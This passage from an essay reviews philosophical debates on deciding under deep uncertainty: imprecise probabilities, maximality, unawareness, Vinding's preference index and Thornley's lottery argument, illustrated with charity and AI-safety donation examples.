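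Questions about next year's politics are easier than questions about the far future, partly because forecasters can often look up how frequently similar things happen. Lewis replies that forecasters soon have to go beyond these frequencies, for example when they judge how much a rumour should change their estimate that an official will lose his job. DiGiovanni thinks intuitions about the whole future may be systematically wrong, in which case we can't assume they are better than chance. The forecasting record is good evidence that rough guesses about the next year contain information. But nobody has scored a guess about the total consequences of a donation, so a forecaster who was consistently biased about them would never find out.

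The other objection is that the choice of probability is arbitrary. The net donation breaks even at a 40% chance that the side effect is good. At 39% it is worth −1, and at 41% it is worth +1. A donor whose evidence can't distinguish 39% from 41% would be deciding whether to give based on an arbitrary choice between them.

Lewis answers that representors are arbitrary too, and that their exact limits can matter more. If a donor's lowest reasonable probability is 41% and the highest is 90%, the donor should give under maximality. If the lowest is 39%, giving is no longer preferred. The same change would lower a best guess in the middle of the range only from 65.5% to 64.5%, and the value of giving from +25.5 to +24.5. Lewis recommends trying several reasonable sets of numbers and being more confident if they agree. That helps when nearly all of them favour one option, but not when the donor's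 estimate is close to 40%.

He also argues that someone with a representor may never learn. Suppose that a representor for a coin of unknown bias includes every possible starting opinion, however resistant to evidence. After 100 heads, some distributions in it still give heads a tiny chance, because their starting point is equivalent to having already observed a billion tails. Similarly, several studies and a systematic review could all find that nets increase the population, and some distributions could still give that conclusion a probability of 50% or less. This is a serious problem for very wide representors. A donor can avoid it by leaving out the distributions that respond most slowly to evidence, but then has to justify where to stop, and Lewis thinks that choosing distributions on this basis looks ad hoc.

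### Treating unawareness as ordinary uncertainty

It may also seem impossible to make a best guess if we haven't thought of the most important consequences. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this unawareness requires no deep change to the usual method. Someone can rationally decide whether to take an umbrella without seeing the weather forecast, even though the forecast might change the decision. Greaves and MacAskill see unawareness of a consideration as similar, because what we should do depends on the evidence and ideas we have now.

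They propose including a catch-all in the calculation for possibilities missing from our list, and treating it like any other possibility. They also say that the best option may be one nobody has thought of yet, but that this doesn't make our estimates of the known options irrational.

The difficulty is choosing a value for the catch-all. Suppose that the possibilities we know of have a combined probability of 90% and make a project worth +10 on average, and that the catch-all has the other 10% and makes the project worth V. The expected value is then:

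0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V = 9 + 0.1 × V

The project is worth doing only if V is above −90. If V could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the total lies between −91 and +109. Setting V to zero would assume that the unknown effects cancel out, and Greaves and MacAskill give no other method for choosing it. Nobody has seen the full long-run results of any similar project, so we can't estimate V from past cases.

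Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the charge of arbitrariness. They reply that a set of credences can be unreasonable even if nobody has a watertight argument against it. As an example, they describe someone who expects only 10¹⁴ future lives, gives AI a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, and thinks that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent only 0.001% of those catastrophes. That spending would save 10,000 lives in expectation:

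10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000

This is 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than nets save. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to be so pessimistic about all three numbers at once. They may well be right, but even these numbers are based on the assumption that the spending does some good. The harder question is whether a reasonable person could think that the spending raises the risk. Greaves and MacAskill call it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. But a donor can doubt that the work helps without insisting on this. Under maximality, the donor has no preference as long as the evidence leaves that possibility open.

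Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) develops a related view. When West first learned of an argument about animals that changed his mind, he already had all the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. He suggests thinking of our estimates as the running results of an unfinished calculation, which makes unawareness seem much less strange, since we act on unfinished calculations all the time. Chess players, for instance, never work out every line, but they have reason to trust their unfinished calculations because they have seen how earlier games ended.

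### Preferring one option by degrees

Vinding accepts the ranges but denies that maximality is the only way to compare them. Like Lewis, he objects that under maximality a single distribution can block a preference that all the others support. He imagines a group of beings who face torture for life. Doing nothing is certain to prevent none of it. The other option has an expected effect somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. Under maximality we have no preference between the two, so we may do nothing. If a tiny piece of new evidence then rules out the extra nanosecond, we have to act. Vinding finds it implausible that so little evidence could matter so much when the far stronger evidence we already had made no difference.

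He thinks something similar happens in ordinary life. Suppose some strange possibility, such as our living in a simulation, means that wearing a seat belt makes injury more likely under one reasonable probability distribution. Under maximality, we would have no preference about seat belts even if we cared only about avoiding injury. If no such distribution exists, we prefer to wear the seat belt, but that preference may vanish at some exact point as we consider the effects of wearing it over longer and longer periods.

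One commenter defended maximality on the grounds that we should drop any distribution that is less plausible than another, so the representor contains only distributions we can't rank. It then makes no sense to call one of them an outlier or to count how many give the same result. Vinding replied that the line between plausible and implausible distributions is blurred, which suggests that plausibility comes in degrees. Lewis likewise thinks we usually have some sense of which distributions are more reasonable. Where we have no such sense, the commenter's defence is convincing, and a single distribution that gives a different result is enough to leave us without a preference.

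As an example of a rule that allows degrees, Vinding offers an index:

degree of preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If A is better than B on every distribution, the degree is simply 1. If A's range is −1 to 9 and B is certain to be worth 0, A has a midpoint of 4 and a half-width of 5, so the degree is 4/5 = 0.8. When B is 0, as here, the index is the share of A's range above zero minus the share below it, or 90% − 10%. This is how it compares with maximality when the alternative is worth 0:

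| Range of A | Preference under maximality | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | A | 1 |
| −1 to 9 | None | 0.8 |
| −20 to +50 | None | 0.43 |
| −48 to +62 | None | 0.13 |
| −49 to +61 | None | 0.11 |

The last two rows show the donation with a known benefit of 7 or 6 units and side effects between −55 and +55. The extra unit makes no difference under maximality but raises the index slightly. Vinding suggests betting more on options with a higher degree of preference, and treating weak preferences as a sign that more research is needed. One judge wondered what a degree of preference means, since whether to prefer A seems to be a yes-or-no question.

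Vinding defends using the midpoint on the grounds that any other point would be biased towards optimism or pessimism, and that the midpoint minimises the largest possible error. In the range from −1 to 9, the midpoint is 4, and no value is more than 5 away from it. But the index depends only on the two ends of the range, so one outlier can still change it greatly. If 99 distributions value an option at +1 and one values it at −9, the range is −9 to +1 and the index is −0.8. Under maximality, the outlier would only remove the preference for the option, but under the index it creates a fairly strong preference against it. Vinding says that a better index might also take account of the distributions between the ends and how well the evidence supports each one.

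Another judge objected that background effects common to both options can reverse the verdict. In Vinding's example with four distributions and a shared background Z, the index favours A by 1/2 when Z is left out and B by 1/2 when Z is included, although Z doesn't change the difference between A and B on any distribution. Vinding replies that such a reversal can happen only where maximality ranks neither option above the other.

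The judge suggested using the midpoint of the differences instead. In the example, the differences are (1, −1, −1, 1), so their midpoint is zero whatever the background. But this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose X is worth (1, 1, −4), Y is worth (−2, 3, −2) and Z is worth 0 on every distribution. The differences between X and Y are (3, −2, −2), with a midpoint of +0.5, so X ranks above Y. Likewise, Y ranks above Z by 0.5 and Z ranks above X by 1.5.

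DiGiovanni has some sympathy with Vinding's criticism of maximality, but he worries that the ends of the ranges are too vague for the index to help. The range from −20 to +50 favours giving because its upper end is further from zero. But if the lower end could reasonably be anywhere from −10 to −80, the index could be anywhere from +0.67 to −0.23, and the donor still can't tell whether to give.

Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unclear, but expects far fewer than under maximality. He thinks the evidence for research and for building up flexible resources is stronger than the evidence against them, so their ranges should lie mostly above zero. He also suggests comparing the strategy that seems best with the one that seems worst, because a larger expected difference should be easier to see. This may not help on his own index. If the best strategy ranges from −10 to +50 and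 the worst from −50 to +10, the best scores 40/60 = 0.67 against the worst, and the same against doing nothing (20/30). Still, even one clear preference between two real strategies would refute the claim that we can never justify preferring one strategy to another.

### Tossing a coin between options

Thornley accepts ranges and most of DiGiovanni's assumptions, but points out that we can also choose at random. Suppose there are three options, and the representor contains two distributions and every mixture of them. The last row shows the result of tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B.

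| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Under maximality, we have no preference between A and C or between B and C. But the coin toss is better than C on both distributions, so we should prefer it to C. This contradicts the conclusion that we can't justify preferring any action to any other.

More generally, if an option isn't best on any distribution in the representor, then some lottery over the other options beats it on all of them. This known result in game theory assumes a finite number of options and a representor that includes mixtures of its distributions. Without the mixtures, it can fail. An option C worth (6, 6) wouldn't be best on either of the two original distributions, but no lottery over A and B beats it on both, because C is best on an even mixture of the two, where A and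 B are each worth 5.

The invented figures for Mogensen's three charities show how this could affect a donor. On one distribution AMF was worth −20 and family planning +15, on the other they were worth +50 and −30, and Make-A-Wish was worth 0 on both. A lottery with a 40% chance of funding AMF and a 60% chance of funding family planning has these values:

0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 15 = +1

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−30) = +2

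The 40:60 gamble has a higher expected value than Make-A-Wish under both probability distributions, so the donor shouldn't choose Make-A-Wish. If each charity's effects grow in proportion to its funding, splitting the money 40:60 would have the same expected values as the gamble without leaving anything to a random draw.

Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is not best on any probability distribution, and permissible to choose one that is the single best option on some distribution. A donor can find a permissible option by picking the probabilities they would give if forced to, then using them to maximise expected value. Thornley remarks that this takes us almost back to where we began.

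Real examples are harder to find. Thornley suggested that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is never best, because no amount of reflection could make it seem better than both $4.99 and $5.01. Buhler asked whether the same test would rule out every donation to every charity. Thornley replied that extreme choices, such as giving away all one's money, could pass. Another commenter pointed out that if a cent makes no difference, $5 isn't worse than the other two amounts either, so the test doesn't show that any option is better. Thornley agreed that the test fails. The donor has to ask instead whether reflection could ever make an option seem at least as good as every alternative, which is much harder to answer.

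Thornley thinks it is wrong to choose an option if we know that some lottery beats it, even if we don't know which one. He imagines someone who remembers finding a third option that was better than B on every distribution, but has forgotten what it was. It would seem wrong for that person to choose B.

Clifton calls the argument neat but doubts, for three reasons, that it offers much guidance. He isn't sure we can tell which options are never best, because we have an enormous number of possible plans. He also thinks being best on one distribution is very weak support. Continuing to work at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one distribution but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Finally, he is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views. Thornley replies that an option his rule forbids could still be permissible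 once we take those views into account.

Clifton's other doubt is about what happens after the coin lands. Someone who prefers the toss to C knows that it will leave them with A if it lands heads and B if it lands tails, and they have no preference between either of these and C. So they prefer the toss to C now, but know they won't prefer its result to C later. Thornley agrees that this is odd, but argues that avoiding it means giving up another plausible principle, for example that we should prefer an option that is better on every distribution.

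The argument doesn't help a donor who has only two options. If the nets are worth between −20 and +50 and keeping the money is worth 0, giving is best on some distributions and keeping the money is best on others. Thornley's rule and maximality both permit either option.
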